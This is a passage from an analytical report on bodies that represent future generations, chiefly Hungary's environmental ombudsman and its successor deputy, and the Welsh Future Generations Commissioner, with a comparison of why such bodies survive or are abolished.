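
In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp said that his office found satisfying solutions to most individual complaints. He also said that the government accepted many of the office's legislative proposals wholly or in part, but no independent count confirms either claim.

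Much of the office's work was for people already alive. Local planning and noise drew the most complaints, and smells were also a common subject. In the village of Heréd, for example, the office found that officials had mishandled a man's complaint about playground noise. Fülöp called his approach "more pragmatic than philosophical". He believed that local communities know their own environmental problems best, and that we have a stronger responsibility for the near future than for the distant future, which later generations will help to shape.

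This approach works well for groundwater, because the people who drink it now want it clean and so will their descendants. It works less well for a danger that nobody has experienced yet, since nobody will complain about it. The office was also supposed to look for emerging problems, and it started six-year research projects on subjects such as climate and energy policy, but the office lasted in its original form for only about three years.

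### From commissioner to deputy

Hungary abolished the separate office of its ombudsman for future generations, though accounts often say it abolished the ombudsman altogether. A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect on 1 January 2012 and put a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights in charge of the ombudsman system. The Commissioner has two deputies, one for national minorities and one for future generations. Parliament elects all three by a two-thirds majority for six-year terms.

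| | Fülöp's office, 2008–2011 | The deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Field | The environment | The interests of future generations |
| Opening an official inquiry | Could do so himself | Proposes it to the Commissioner |
| Going to the Constitutional Court | Could do so himself | Proposes it to the Commissioner |
| Calling on polluters to stop, or suing them | Yes | No |
| Proposing new laws | Yes | Yes |

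The official explanation of the new constitution did not say why such a large change was necessary. Krajnyák cites the argument that a growing number of ombudsmen would interpret rights differently and come into conflict. The change also affected the minorities ombudsman, so it was not aimed only at the ombudsman for future generations. But Fülöp told the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development that there had been an attempt to abolish his office entirely. He credits its survival as a deputy's post to the support of hundreds of campaign groups, religious organisations and some political forces.

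Fülöp opposed the merger. He argued that environmental problems involve so many fields, from transport to energy, that an ombudsman working under somebody else could not analyse them properly. He used his right to go to the Constitutional Court to challenge the law that dissolved the old system. Before the court ruled, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who benefited from the merger, became the legal successor to Fülöp's office. The Commissioner chose not to continue the challenge, so the court rejected it in June 2012.

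Fülöp left in August 2012, 21 months before his term was due to end.

How much the office lost is debatable. Krajnyák notes that the old ombudsman seldom used his powers against polluters, because using them would have meant doing part of the environmental authorities' job. By the time of his first report, Fülöp had joined four court cases and started one. But the radar case depended on his right to go to court, and one protected water supply may be worth more than dozens of opinions on draft laws. Polluters or ministries might also have cooperated because they knew he could sue, which would not show up in a count of lawsuits.

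The new constitution also gave the deputy some things that Fülöp had lacked, such as a requirement that the state and everyone else preserve natural resources for future generations. Fülöp had asked for an explicit mention of future generations, although the drafters might have included one without him. They did not accept his proposal to include the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty.

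Debisso and Szabó point out that the deputy can now, in principle, deal with state debt, education and health care. This is a wider field than Fülöp's, but almost any law affects future generations, so the deputy has had to choose where to concentrate. Nearly all the work that Krajnyák describes is still environmental.

### The deputy in the Constitutional Court

The deputy has had the most visible influence through the Constitutional Court. In 2017 the court ruled that it was unconstitutional to sell land in Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected natural areas, without legal guarantees for the land's conservation. The court relied on a brief from the Commissioner and the deputy.

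A year later the court rejected a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells. The President had brought the case, and both he and the court cited the deputy's arguments. The court also made precaution a constitutional requirement, which Fülöp had failed to achieve when the constitution was drafted. But many other organisations, including the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, had also supported the President's case.

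The strongest evidence of the deputy's own influence comes from 2020. He thought changes to the laws on forests and nature protection had illegally weakened existing safeguards, and asked the Commissioner to challenge them before the court. The Commissioner agreed, and the court annulled the provisions, a more direct result than most future-generations bodies have achieved. The court held that the state manages natural assets as a trustee for future generations, and must protect those assets even against the economic interests of people alive today.

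However, a judgment does not always settle the matter. In 2020 parliament considered another bill on wells, this time to make irrigation easier. Krajnyák reports that the final law was better than the first draft, which the deputy had criticised, but that it left the government to resolve some of his constitutional objections. In 2019 he also proposed stricter rules on environmental liability, including public funds for urgent clean-ups and a law on past pollution. Several ministries contributed, but parliament had not adopted the proposal when Krajnyák completed her study.

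Most of this evidence comes from sympathetic sources. Szabó had held the deputy's post and was a judge on the Constitutional Court when the article appeared, while Debisso was an adviser at the justice ministry. Krajnyák says she selected a handful of examples from the deputy's achievements, so her cases cannot show how often he failed. A count of how often the Commissioner refused his requests to go to court would be especially useful.

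### Depending on the Commissioner

Debisso and Szabó argue that the deputy's position under the Commissioner can be an advantage when an issue affects both living and future people. In the summer of 2013 the town of Ózd shut off public water taps because some poor families had not paid their bills. The Commissioner and the deputy issued a joint report arguing that everyone has a right to a minimum amount of drinking water, even if they cannot pay for it. Krajnyák adds that the deputies have gained independence over time, with their own secretariat, more staff and wider responsibilities.

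The other deputy's recent experience suggests that this independence has limits. Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (2026) reports criticism from TASZ, a Hungarian civil liberties group. In 2025 the minorities deputy's warning about a law that lets municipalities protect their "local identity" disappeared from the Commissioner's website, as did statements on segregation in church schools. The deputy had warned that local rules made under the law might violate fundamental rights. In June 2026 the Commissioner, Imre Juhász, published his own report on essentially the same problem with the law.

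The documents did not concern future generations, and the later report suggests the warning was reasonable. But both deputies work under the same Commissioner, and if he can remove one deputy's warning from the website, he could presumably remove the other's. That would be a serious loss for an official who works mostly by publishing and persuading.

### Since the 2026 election

Parliament elected the environmental lawyer Gyula Bándi as deputy commissioner in February 2017 by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. It re-elected him on 7 December 2022, with 163 votes in favour, for a six-year term that would run until late 2028 (Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*, 2022). He was still in the post on 6 May 2025, when he attended a parliamentary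 committee's discussion of the office's annual report (Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, *The Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and His Two Deputies Attended the Meeting*, 2025). It is unconfirmed whether he has stayed in the post since the change of government in 2026.

The Commissioner above Bándi has changed since Ákos Kozma nominated him for a second term. Kozma became a constitutional judge, and President Tamás Sulyok nominated Juhász to replace him (Sándor Palace's *Head of State nominates new ombudsman*).

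After the election of 12 April 2026, the new parliament amended the constitution. Népszava's *Kettős nyomás* (2026) reports that the amendment removed Sulyok from the presidency and ended the terms of five constitutional judges. Four of them, including the court's president, Péter Polt, left on 1 September because of a new age limit of 70. The fifth had already left under another provision. Future judges will serve nine years instead of twelve, and the judges will again choose their own president (Kovács (2026), in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). On 15 September parliament elected five new judges, all Tisza party candidates, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026).

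A third of the court's 15 members are therefore new. They could extend the rulings of 2017 to 2020, which are the deputy's main means of restraining parliament, or interpret them more narrowly. He also still needs the Commissioner's agreement to bring a case.

The government is also setting up a national environmental authority, which will start work on 1 January 2027. It will handle conservation, waste, water and climate protection, and take over the environmental licensing and inspection of battery factories. A "green guard" of at least 50 people will act against offences such as illegal dumping, forest damage and illegal well drilling (Ancsy (2026), in *Kormányszóvivő*).

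The new authority could fill part of the gap left in 2012, when the ombudsman lost his powers against polluters. It may also help with a problem Fülöp described in 2016, when he said that Hungary's environmental authorities had lost money and much of their independence within government. But it will be no substitute for an ombudsman when the government causes the damage. According to Székely's *Új környezetvédelmi csúcsszerv jön létre januártól* (2026), it will split off from the environment ministry under the direction of László Gajdos. It is unlikely to challenge a ministry in court as Fülöp did over the radar station.

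## The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Wales gave its main public bodies a legal duty to consider the future and appointed a commissioner mainly to help them do it, whereas Israel and Hungary each gave a single official powers over particular laws and decisions. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act became law in April 2015, and most of it took effect a year later. In *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), Minnis (2026) counts 55 bodies that must follow the Act, including the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and the national museum.

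The Act sets seven goals. Wales should be prosperous, resilient (mainly meaning healthy ecosystems), healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. Each body must publish objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals, take steps to meet those objectives and report its progress every year.

Public bodies must also take account of five "ways of working" when they make decisions. Suppose a council wants to close a swimming pool to balance its budget:

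| Way of working | What the council has to consider |
|---|---|
| Long-term | Whether this year's saving is worth the loss to people who would use the pool in future |
| Prevention | Whether less exercise now will mean more illness later |
| Integration | How the closure affects the seven goals and other bodies' objectives, such as the health board's |
| Collaboration | Whether the health board or a charity could help to run the pool |
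| Involvement | What residents think, including groups the council seldom hears from |

After considering all this, the council may still close the pool. The Act governs how public bodies decide much more than what they decide.

Two officials monitor the public bodies. Welsh ministers appoint the Future Generations Commissioner for seven years to guard the interests of future generations, advise public bodies, and assess how far they are meeting their objectives. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, when Derek Walker succeeded her. The Auditor General for Wales must examine each public body at least once between Senedd elections to see whether it followed the five ways of working when it set its objectives and acted on them.

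These jobs overlap, and the two offices have signed an agreement on how to divide the work. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, told a Senedd inquiry that nobody starting from scratch would necessarily design the duties this way.

### How a section 20 review works

The Commissioner's strongest power is a review under section 20 of the Act, which examines how well public bodies are safeguarding future people's ability to meet their needs. It has six steps:

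1. The Commissioner chooses a subject and the bodies to examine, and sets terms of reference.
2. Those bodies must take part and supply evidence.
3. The Commissioner's staff study documents and interview the people involved.
4. The Commissioner publishes a report, which may include recommendations.
5. Each body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or decides to deal with the problem in another way.
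6. It must publish its response, and if it refuses, it must give its reasons.

Minnis writes that public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, while Walker says they are not required to carry them out. Both descriptions are fair, because a body may lawfully reject a recommendation if it publishes a good reason, but it may not ignore one.

Howe used the power twice. In 2020 she examined how nine public bodies spent £6.3 billion a year on buildings, goods and services. According to Wales247, she concluded that they often did not spend it in the interests of future generations, and that the Welsh Government was not giving clear leadership.

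In January 2022 the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales began a review of the Welsh government. Her office analysed government documents and held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, officials and others. She reported that civil servants were proud of the Act but did not always understand in detail how to apply it, and that its success so far owed more to leadership and commitment than to established procedures.

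The review recommended only that the government keep improving and publish a plan with deadlines and annual progress reports. The government now has an improvement plan, which the Commissioner's office helps to monitor. But a government could do all of this without changing any particular policy, so its compliance is weak evidence that the Commissioner's review power is strong. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd inquiry it was unclear whether section 20 reviews had led to any change.

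Howe told the same inquiry that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act. If she is right, the number of reviews understates the power's effect, although she was giving evidence about her own record.

Walker announced a third review on 15 July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy") examines how ministers and public bodies plan energy policy and infrastructure. A review of energy could produce more specific recommendations, which would make it easier to tell whether public bodies follow them.

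### What the Commissioner cannot do

The Commissioner cannot stop a decision, fine a public body or take one to court. Walker called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*), but he could only try to persuade others to impose it.

Other Welsh commissioners have more power. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, sorts the commissioners into regulators, champions and promoters. The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator, who can hold organisations to legal standards. The Children's Commissioner is a champion, who protects the rights of a particular group. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, who encourages and advises, and Walker calls this the weakest type.

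### The Act in court

People challenging public bodies have had no more success with the Act. Opponents of closing Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, in Neath Port Talbot, relied on it to challenge the council's decision, but the High Court refused permission for a full judicial review. The judge regarded the Act as creating a target duty, which commits public bodies to broad aims without entitling any individual to a particular result. On this view, judicial review is the wrong way to enforce it.

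A refusal of permission carries less weight as a precedent than a judgment after a full hearing, so another court could take a different view. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, thinks judges could enforce some parts of the Act, such as the duties to take account of the five ways of working and of ministers' guidance. These duties are procedural, and courts have long enforced similar ones in environmental law.

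Even if Smyth is right, winning in court might not achieve much. A court could find that a council had failed to consider the long-term effects of closing a school, and order it to decide again. The council could then consider those effects and still close the school.

Nobody has yet used the Act to overturn a decision, according to several submissions to the Senedd inquiry. Food Sense Wales, which campaigns on food policy, cited failed attempts to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible for the Act until the 2026 election, told the inquiry that the government had chosen not to give people legally enforceable rights against public bodies.

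### The M4 relief road

The claim that the Act can stop a major project rests mainly on the M4 relief road. In March 2016 the Welsh ministers published draft orders for 23 kilometres of six-lane motorway south of Newport, to relieve congestion on the existing M4. Swansea Bay News' *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises ‘balanced package’* gives the estimated cost as £1.6 billion. The road would have crossed the Gwent Levels, an area of protected wetland and historic landscape.

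Howe raised concerns with the minister in June 2016 and then opposed the road at a public inquiry. In her *Proof of evidence*, she argued that under the Act such proposals were clearly expected to follow the five ways of working and contribute as much as possible to all seven goals. When Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, rejected the road in June 2019, Howe welcomed his "brave decision" and repeated her view that the road was a short-term, 20th-century solution (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

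The planning inspector had reached the opposite conclusion. After an inquiry that sat for 83 days, he recommended that the road go ahead with some modifications. He accepted that it would substantially harm the wildlife of the Gwent Levels, but thought its advantages outweighed the harm. He also found that the road would be at least sound value for money, and probably good value.

Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*, gave two separate reasons for overruling him:

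- **Money.** On 29 April the Cabinet had decided that the government could not afford the road alongside its other priorities. The road would therefore not be built in the foreseeable future, so Drakeford could not justify forcing people to sell their land for it.
- **The environment.** Even if the money had been available, he would have refused. He gave more weight than the inspector did to the harm to wildlife and the permanent damage to a historic landscape.

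The lack of money was enough to stop the road. That reason had no obvious connection to the Act, although a government may well protect future generations by spending on something else. Drakeford did not mention the Act when he explained either reason, but he listed the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires, among the things he had considered.

The Act could more plausibly have influenced his view of the environmental harm. But planning decisions took account of harm to protected sites long before 2015, and the Act does not specify how much weight that harm should have. The Act's goals also conflicted. According to an official assessment, lone parents and people in deprived areas would benefit moderately from the road and be moderately worse off without it, so someone who cared most about a more equal Wales could have used the Act to argue for the road.

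The timing is another reason for doubt. The Act was in force throughout the inquiry, while the government was arguing for the road and saying it had the money. By the time of the decision, the government's finances looked worse and Wales had a new First Minister, Drakeford, who took office in December 2018. Howe's opposition may have made the road easier to reject, but the evidence does not show that the road would have gone ahead without her or the Act.

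The argument over the M4 has continued. In June 2026 the new Plaid Cymru government ruled out the same route, which its deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, said "isn't a credible option for us" (Thomas, *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road ‘off the table’*). The government was still considering other road schemes and public transport. In October, before another announcement on the M4, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) warned the government not to "take Wales backwards".

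### Whether public bodies have changed

Official reviewers broadly agree that the Act has changed how public bodies talk and plan more than what they do. In *No time to lose* (2025), Crompton, the Auditor General for Wales, concluded that the Act was influencing long-term planning and some day-to-day decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He found that some bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and that the health system in particular still had progress to make.

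The Commissioner's examinations cover every public body, so they are less likely than a collection of success stories to give a flattering picture. But his legal duty, which he would like broadened, is to examine how bodies set their objectives and the steps they take to meet them, not whether people's lives improve as a result.

*Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee, reached a similar conclusion after an inquiry that received 59 written submissions and heard from nearly 350 members of the public. The committee, which included members of four parties, found good practice in some areas but little system-wide change. The Senedd's press release had a blunter headline, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026).

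Several critics told the committee that public bodies used the Act's language without changing their decisions. The Institute of Welsh Affairs called this "future-generations washing". The Welsh Sports Association said that public bodies too often cut services with long-term benefits because the law does not require them to provide them. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, cited an estimate that half of the Welsh Government's spending harms the climate and nature.

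Local councils complained instead that the Act creates too much paperwork. Councils, health boards and other services work together in 13 Public Services Boards, each of which must assess well-being in its area and write a plan every five years. The Vale of Glamorgan Council said preparing these documents takes up nearly half of each cycle and distracts from the problems they describe. Denbighshire's council added that little changes in five years, so each assessment is likely to repeat the last.

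Public involvement was the weakest of the five ways of working. Most people who took part in the committee's public sessions had not heard much about the Act, though they liked its aims once someone explained them. One participant said the council listened only on minor matters, such as choosing park benches. Such sessions help explain why some people are frustrated, but they can't establish how common the frustration is. However, research by Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University is consistent with the complaints. It found that public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involve people.

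Walker's own evidence is more positive. The Commissioner's *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) made 50 recommendations, 46 of them for the Welsh Government. By July 2026, 50 public bodies had replied, and they had adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%, according to the Commissioner's *Cymru Can* (2026). All 13 Public Services Boards were assessing the risks of climate change in their areas, up from half before the report.

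A risk assessment is progress, but it protects people only once a board acts on it. Some boards might also have started one without Walker's advice.

Walker's office also surveyed its stakeholders, and 86% had a positive impression of it. The committee reports that nearly 80% said they had at least a fairly good understanding of the Act, while *Cymru Can* puts the share at over 80%. Both figures describe people who already deal with the office. Building Communities Trust, which works with local groups, told the committee that the vast majority of these groups knew little or nothing about the Act.

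### Progress towards the seven goals

The Act's effects should eventually show up in the 50 national indicators that ministers use to track progress towards the goals. The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* (2025) contains 20 assessments of progress towards national targets, and half show an improvement since 2015.

| Better | Worse, or no real progress |
|---|---|
| Some environmental measures | Healthy life expectancy fell |
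| Certain pay gaps narrowed | Community cohesion and participation fell |
| Volunteering increased | Poverty and health inequalities persisted |

None of these changes shows whether the Act works. It applied to most major public bodies at once, so there is no similar group of Welsh bodies without it for comparison. Brexit, the pandemic and the rise in the cost of living happened in the same decade. Healthy life expectancy might have fallen further without the Act. Greenhouse gas emissions fell in Wales, but they also fell in other parts of the United Kingdom that have no such law.

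Comparing Wales with similar regions of England would be more informative, though the two also differ in their governments and health policies. Researchers could also check whether planning and spending changed more at the eight bodies that came under the Act only in 2024 than at those covered since 2016. However, eight is a small number, and these bodies may have adopted some of the Act's ideas before then, as universities and the Football Association of Wales have done without any legal duty.

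Public bodies report their progress in ways that make any such study harder. They do not have to judge their work against the national indicators, and they set objectives over different periods and in different forms. Walker told the committee that this makes it impossible to assess how far public bodies have met their objectives.

The last government hired a research fellow to design a full evaluation and then considered the options and costs, but left the decision to its successor. Eleven years after the Act became law, the main evidence about its effects is therefore still the opinions of auditors, officials and campaigners.

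### Budget and independence

The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the Commissioner's office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. That is about £1 for every £19,000 of public spending. An office this small can advise and publicise but cannot examine many decisions in detail.

*Cymru Can* quotes the committee as saying Walker and his team offer "good value for money". The committee was mostly repeating what stakeholders had told it, and some of those stakeholders receive advice and support from Walker's office. Crompton has not assessed the Act's value for money and told the committee that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible. The Institute of Welsh Affairs wanted closer scrutiny of the office's spending and output.

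The M4 decision shows why the office's value is hard to calculate. The road would have cost a thousand times the office's annual budget, so even a tiny influence on the decision would matter a great deal. But whether that influence was good or bad depends on whether the inspector or the First Minister was right about the road.

The government also controls the budget of the Commissioner, who is supposed to criticise it. Section 20 reviews cost extra, and the Commissioner used to pay for them from reserves. Walker says a change in accounting rules has stopped him from holding reserves, which leaves him more dependent on ministers when he wants to investigate them. The committee called this unacceptable. It recommended that the government consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, with the change in place by early 2029, in time for the next appointment.

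### Proposed reforms

The Labour government that left office in May 2026 was open to a general review of the Act but resisted most of the more specific changes:

| Proposal | Supporters | Labour government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Review the whole Act | Walker, Crompton, the committee | Accepted in principle, but left to the next government |
| Change how public bodies measure their impact | Crompton, the committee | Accepted in principle |
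| Ring-fence money for prevention | Walker | Rejected |
| Find other ways to encourage spending on prevention | Crompton, the committee | Rejected |
| Let the Commissioner start legal challenges | The committee, Climate Cymru, Race Equality First | Saw no need to change enforcement |

The government argued that ring-fencing money for prevention would make it harder for local bodies to manage their own budgets. It also said that prevention should influence every decision, which makes it hard to separate from other spending. A council could count the swimming pool, for example, as either prevention or leisure. But Walker's office is already working with five public bodies to identify what they spend on prevention, and 32 in total have committed to doing so, which suggests that useful estimates are possible. The committee did not accept the government's argument.

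Opinion on legal powers was fairly evenly split. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, complained that the Act specifies no consequences for public bodies whose decisions do not advance the goals. The Welsh NHS Confederation and others feared that stricter enforcement would make public bodies concentrate on avoiding legal trouble instead of working together. Two academics warned the committee about what happened to Israel's commissioner.

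The committee wanted the government to consider letting the Commissioner go to court when a decision is "contrary to the principles and goals of the Act". That test would be hard to apply in a case like the M4, because a judge would have to decide whether wetlands matter more than jobs or traffic, and judges usually leave such choices to politicians. Losing one large case could also use up much of the Commissioner's £1.6 million budget.

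Howe suggested a narrower power, to go to court when a public body fails to do what a section 20 review requires. This looks more workable, since a judge can easily check whether a body has supplied evidence or published a response. It would make the existing duties harder to evade, though it would not let the Commissioner overturn a decision. Howe also wanted a formal right to follow up on past reviews.

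Plaid Cymru, which formed a government after the May 2026 election, had promised to review the Act and work with the Commissioner to make sure it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". The pledge leaves open whether he should be able to go to court and who should fund his office. Walker asked the new ministers to reply to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November 2026 and wants the review to include a national public conversation. The committee recommended that the government finish a draft by June 2027, so that any changes can take effect before the next Senedd election in 2030. Walker's term ends that year, and unless the law changes, ministers will choose his successor.

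## Can a strong body survive?

Wales's commissioner has lasted ten years with modest powers, while Israel and Hungary gave their officials stronger powers and took those powers away within about five years. Some sceptics conclude that short-sighted politicians will never create strong bodies, and others that politicians will sometimes create them but will abolish them once they get in the way.

The philosopher Michael Kates calls the first of these the bootstrap objection, as Rose explains in a comparison of future-generations bodies published online in January 2025. If a democracy neglects the future, expecting it to create a body that would end the neglect is like expecting people to lift themselves up by their own bootstraps. Karsten Jensen similarly asks why a society that gives future people's interests too little weight would reform its democracy to represent them. Kates thinks reformers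 should first change politicians' incentives, for example by abolishing the filibuster, which lets a minority of US senators block a bill.

This objection applies only to strong bodies, since a weak one threatens nobody. Politicians might even welcome a weak body, because it makes them look far-sighted while they give up little.

Rose calls the opposite claim the inverted bootstrap objection. On this view, elected politicians come to see a strong body's power as illegitimate and conflict with it until they abolish it. In *Future generations in democracy* (2015), Jensen gives some reasons politicians might object: representing future people violates political equality, can distort debate and undermines the autonomy of the living. He thinks existing institutions could consider future people's interests without giving them representatives.

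### Whether politicians will create one

Rose compared eight bodies run by independent experts. He counts a body as strong if it rests on an ordinary law passed by parliament, or something firmer, and has at least one hard power. Only the original offices in Israel, Hungary and Wales qualify. If Kates is right, these three should have appeared only where conditions were unusually favourable, so Rose checked five conditions that ought to make such a reform easier:

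| Condition | Why it should help | Israel, 2001 | Hungary, 2008 | Wales, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few governing parties | Fewer partners can block the reform | No | Yes | In between |
| Political institutions that are young and often change | Fewer people have a stake in the existing rules | No | No | Yes |
| High economic growth | Governments feel more secure | No | No | Yes |
| Low unemployment | Governments feel more secure | No | No | Yes |
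| Widespread values such as altruism and environmental concern | Voters are more open to the idea | In between | In between | Yes |

Wales fits Kates's prediction well. Israel met none of the conditions and Hungary only one, yet they created the two most powerful bodies of the eight. This is good evidence against the claim that strong bodies are impossible, or possible only in unusually far-sighted times.

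It is weaker evidence that they are easy to create. Rose points out that nobody knows how many attempts have failed, and there are only three successes. The conditions are also indirect measures. Members of a government may feel safe when unemployment is low, but that does not show that they care about the next century.

Politicians also weakened both offices before approving them. The original Israeli bill, as Kopča (2024) describes it in a bachelor's thesis, *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, would have created a separate public corporation with authority over the government as well as parliament. Ministers would have had to consult the commissioner before issuing regulations of special interest to future generations. The governing coalition reduced this to a unit inside parliament that dealt mainly with bills. In Hungary, the parties limited the ombudsman's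 mandate to the environment to win enough votes. Kates therefore seems wrong that short-sighted politicians never create strong bodies, but partly right that they resist creating very strong ones.

Reformers may also face less resistance than his objection implies. It depends on democracies being very short-sighted, but delay reduced support only moderately in the experiments on policy discounting.

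### Whether politicians will abolish it

The two bodies with the highest scores on Rose's 21-point measure of formal powers both lost their independence or disappeared:

| Body | Years | Score | Strong by Rose's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | Yes |
| Israel's commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | Yes |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner | Since 2012 | 13 | No |
| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | 12 | Yes |
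| Canada's environment commissioner | Since 1996 | Below 12 | No |
| Malta's guardian | Since 2012 | Below 12 | No |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Below 12 (same as Malta) | No |
| France's council | 1993–1995 | 6 | No |

But weak bodies disappeared too. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations had only two instruments, both weak, and depended heavily on the government. Its president resigned in protest when the government decided to test nuclear weapons, and its posts stayed empty after the first term. Even a body with no power over a government can evidently come into serious conflict with it.

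The Labour government and the devolved governments set up the UK Sustainable Development Commission in 2000. It had a staff of 60, far more than Hungary's ombudsman, but it also relied on government money. After Labour lost power, the new government in London ended the commission's funding, partly on the grounds that it needed to cut spending.

In Wales, at least, the abolition of the weak commission led to a stronger body. The Welsh government responded by appointing Peter Davies, the commission's former Welsh member, as its own interim commissioner. Rose and Hoffmann credit him and the Welsh environment minister, Jane Davidson, with moving Wales towards the law that created the present office.

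Governments therefore ended two of the three strong bodies and two of the five weak ones. This difference is too small to mean much. If four of the eight bodies had failed at random, there would have been a 50% chance that at least two of the three strong ones failed, and about a 21% chance that the two highest scorers both did.

The result also depends on how one counts Hungary. Rose treats the ombudsman and the deputy who replaced him as two bodies, so a single reform produces one failure and one survivor. The later fact sheets in Rose and Hoffmann instead describe one office that has existed since 2008 and lost its independence. On that count, governments abolished one of the three strong bodies and two of the four weak ones, so strong bodies would look slightly safer. But if a strong body survives only by losing its independence, that still supports the view that strong bodies do not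 stay strong.

The reasons for Hungary's change are also unclear. It was part of a wider constitutional overhaul, so the government might have made it even if the ombudsman had not antagonized anyone. Jones, O’Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, think his interventions against private and government interests probably created pressure to weaken him. Rose and Hoffmann add that he had come into conflict with a wealthy supporter of Viktor Orbán's government. The overhaul and these conflicts could both have contributed to the change.

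That leaves Israel as the clearest case of politicians abolishing a body because it was strong. Kopča reports that before the fourth bill to abolish the office, members of parliament had submitted three others, all with little chance of success. So hostility to the office was not new in 2006, but until then it had not been strong enough to threaten the office's survival.

Jones and colleagues find a clearer pattern because they compare different cases, the bodies in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales. The three that only research, advise and educate, in Finland, Scotland and Singapore, have all lasted. Jones and colleagues suggest that Finland's parliamentary committee has enough power to matter but not enough to provoke a serious challenge. However, their comparison leaves out the French and British bodies, which makes weak bodies seem more likely to survive than they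 are.

### What else might explain survival

Rose concludes that bodies last longest when they have moderate powers, a strong legal basis and some mutual dependence with politicians. The evidence that a legal basis helps a body survive is about as good as the evidence that great strength hurts its chances. Of the eight bodies, only France's council and the UK commission had no law passed by parliament behind them, and both failed. Malta's guardian scores the same on formal powers as the UK commission did, but it has a statute and has survived.

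Mutual dependence is harder to judge. Malta's guardian depends on the government for money. Its members once resigned because they had so little, and its budget and staff then grew. Wales's commissioner also depends on ministers for money. But Israel's commissioner depended on parliament for his budget and on its Speaker for a second term. His office could easily have been counted as a balanced case if it had survived.

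Wales's commissioner has lasted about as long as the UK commission did, so the office's survival so far does not prove that its design is safe.

A 2023 comparison by von Knebel, which Kopča summarises, measures success more broadly. It covers nine national bodies with an explicit commitment to future generations, including some that no longer exist. Von Knebel rated each from 0 to 5 on power, time horizon, range, longevity, public reception, impartiality and feasibility. Wales's commissioner had the highest average, at 4.1. The lowest were Israel's commission, at 1.5, and New Zealand's Commission for the Future (1977–1982), at 1.2.

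Both comparisons favour the Welsh office over the Israeli one as a model that can last. Israel's office ranks second of eight for formal powers in Rose's study but second from last in von Knebel's, because von Knebel was not measuring powers alone. One of von Knebel's seven ratings is longevity, so it would be circular to use the averages to explain why Israel's office was short-lived. But longevity accounts for only part of the gap, since full marks for it would have raised Israel's average by at most 0.7 points, to 2.2. Some of the other ratings, such as public reception, may also be lower because the office failed.

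### Ways to protect a body

Politicians have ended these bodies by changing the law (Hungary), withdrawing the money (Britain) and leaving posts empty (Israel and France). A safeguard against one of these methods may be useless against the others.

| Protection | Where politicians have tried it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional status | Hungary | A two-thirds majority replaced the constitution |
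| Cross-party support at the start | Israel and Hungary | Later majorities turned against both offices |
| Citizens' panels | Apparently nowhere, as a protection | Unknown |
| Appointment by parliament | Hungary, and Israel through the Speaker | Neither office kept its independence |
| Duty to answer advice, without a veto | Wales and Belgium | Both bodies still exist |

**Constitutional status** makes a body harder to abolish, but only if its opponents lack the votes to change the constitution. It might have helped in Israel, where a simple majority could amend the law. Some scholars want voters to approve such protection in a referendum, which would give a later government a stronger reason to leave the body alone.

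The harder it is to abolish a body, the more serious the democratic objection to protecting it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari criticise proposals for expert panels that can veto elected politicians' decisions and that voters cannot abolish. Their criticism is a good reason not to make a powerful body permanent, but a much weaker objection to requiring a two-thirds vote to abolish a purely advisory one.

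**Cross-party support** helped to create the offices in Israel and Hungary, but that support did not last. Governments ended four bodies, all close to a change of government, so a body needs the support of the parties that will govern next. Finland partly builds in this support by drawing its committee's 17 members from every party in proportion to the party's seats.

Wales's commissioner now faces this test for the first time, under the new Plaid Cymru government, whose promised review of the Act could weaken or strengthen his position.

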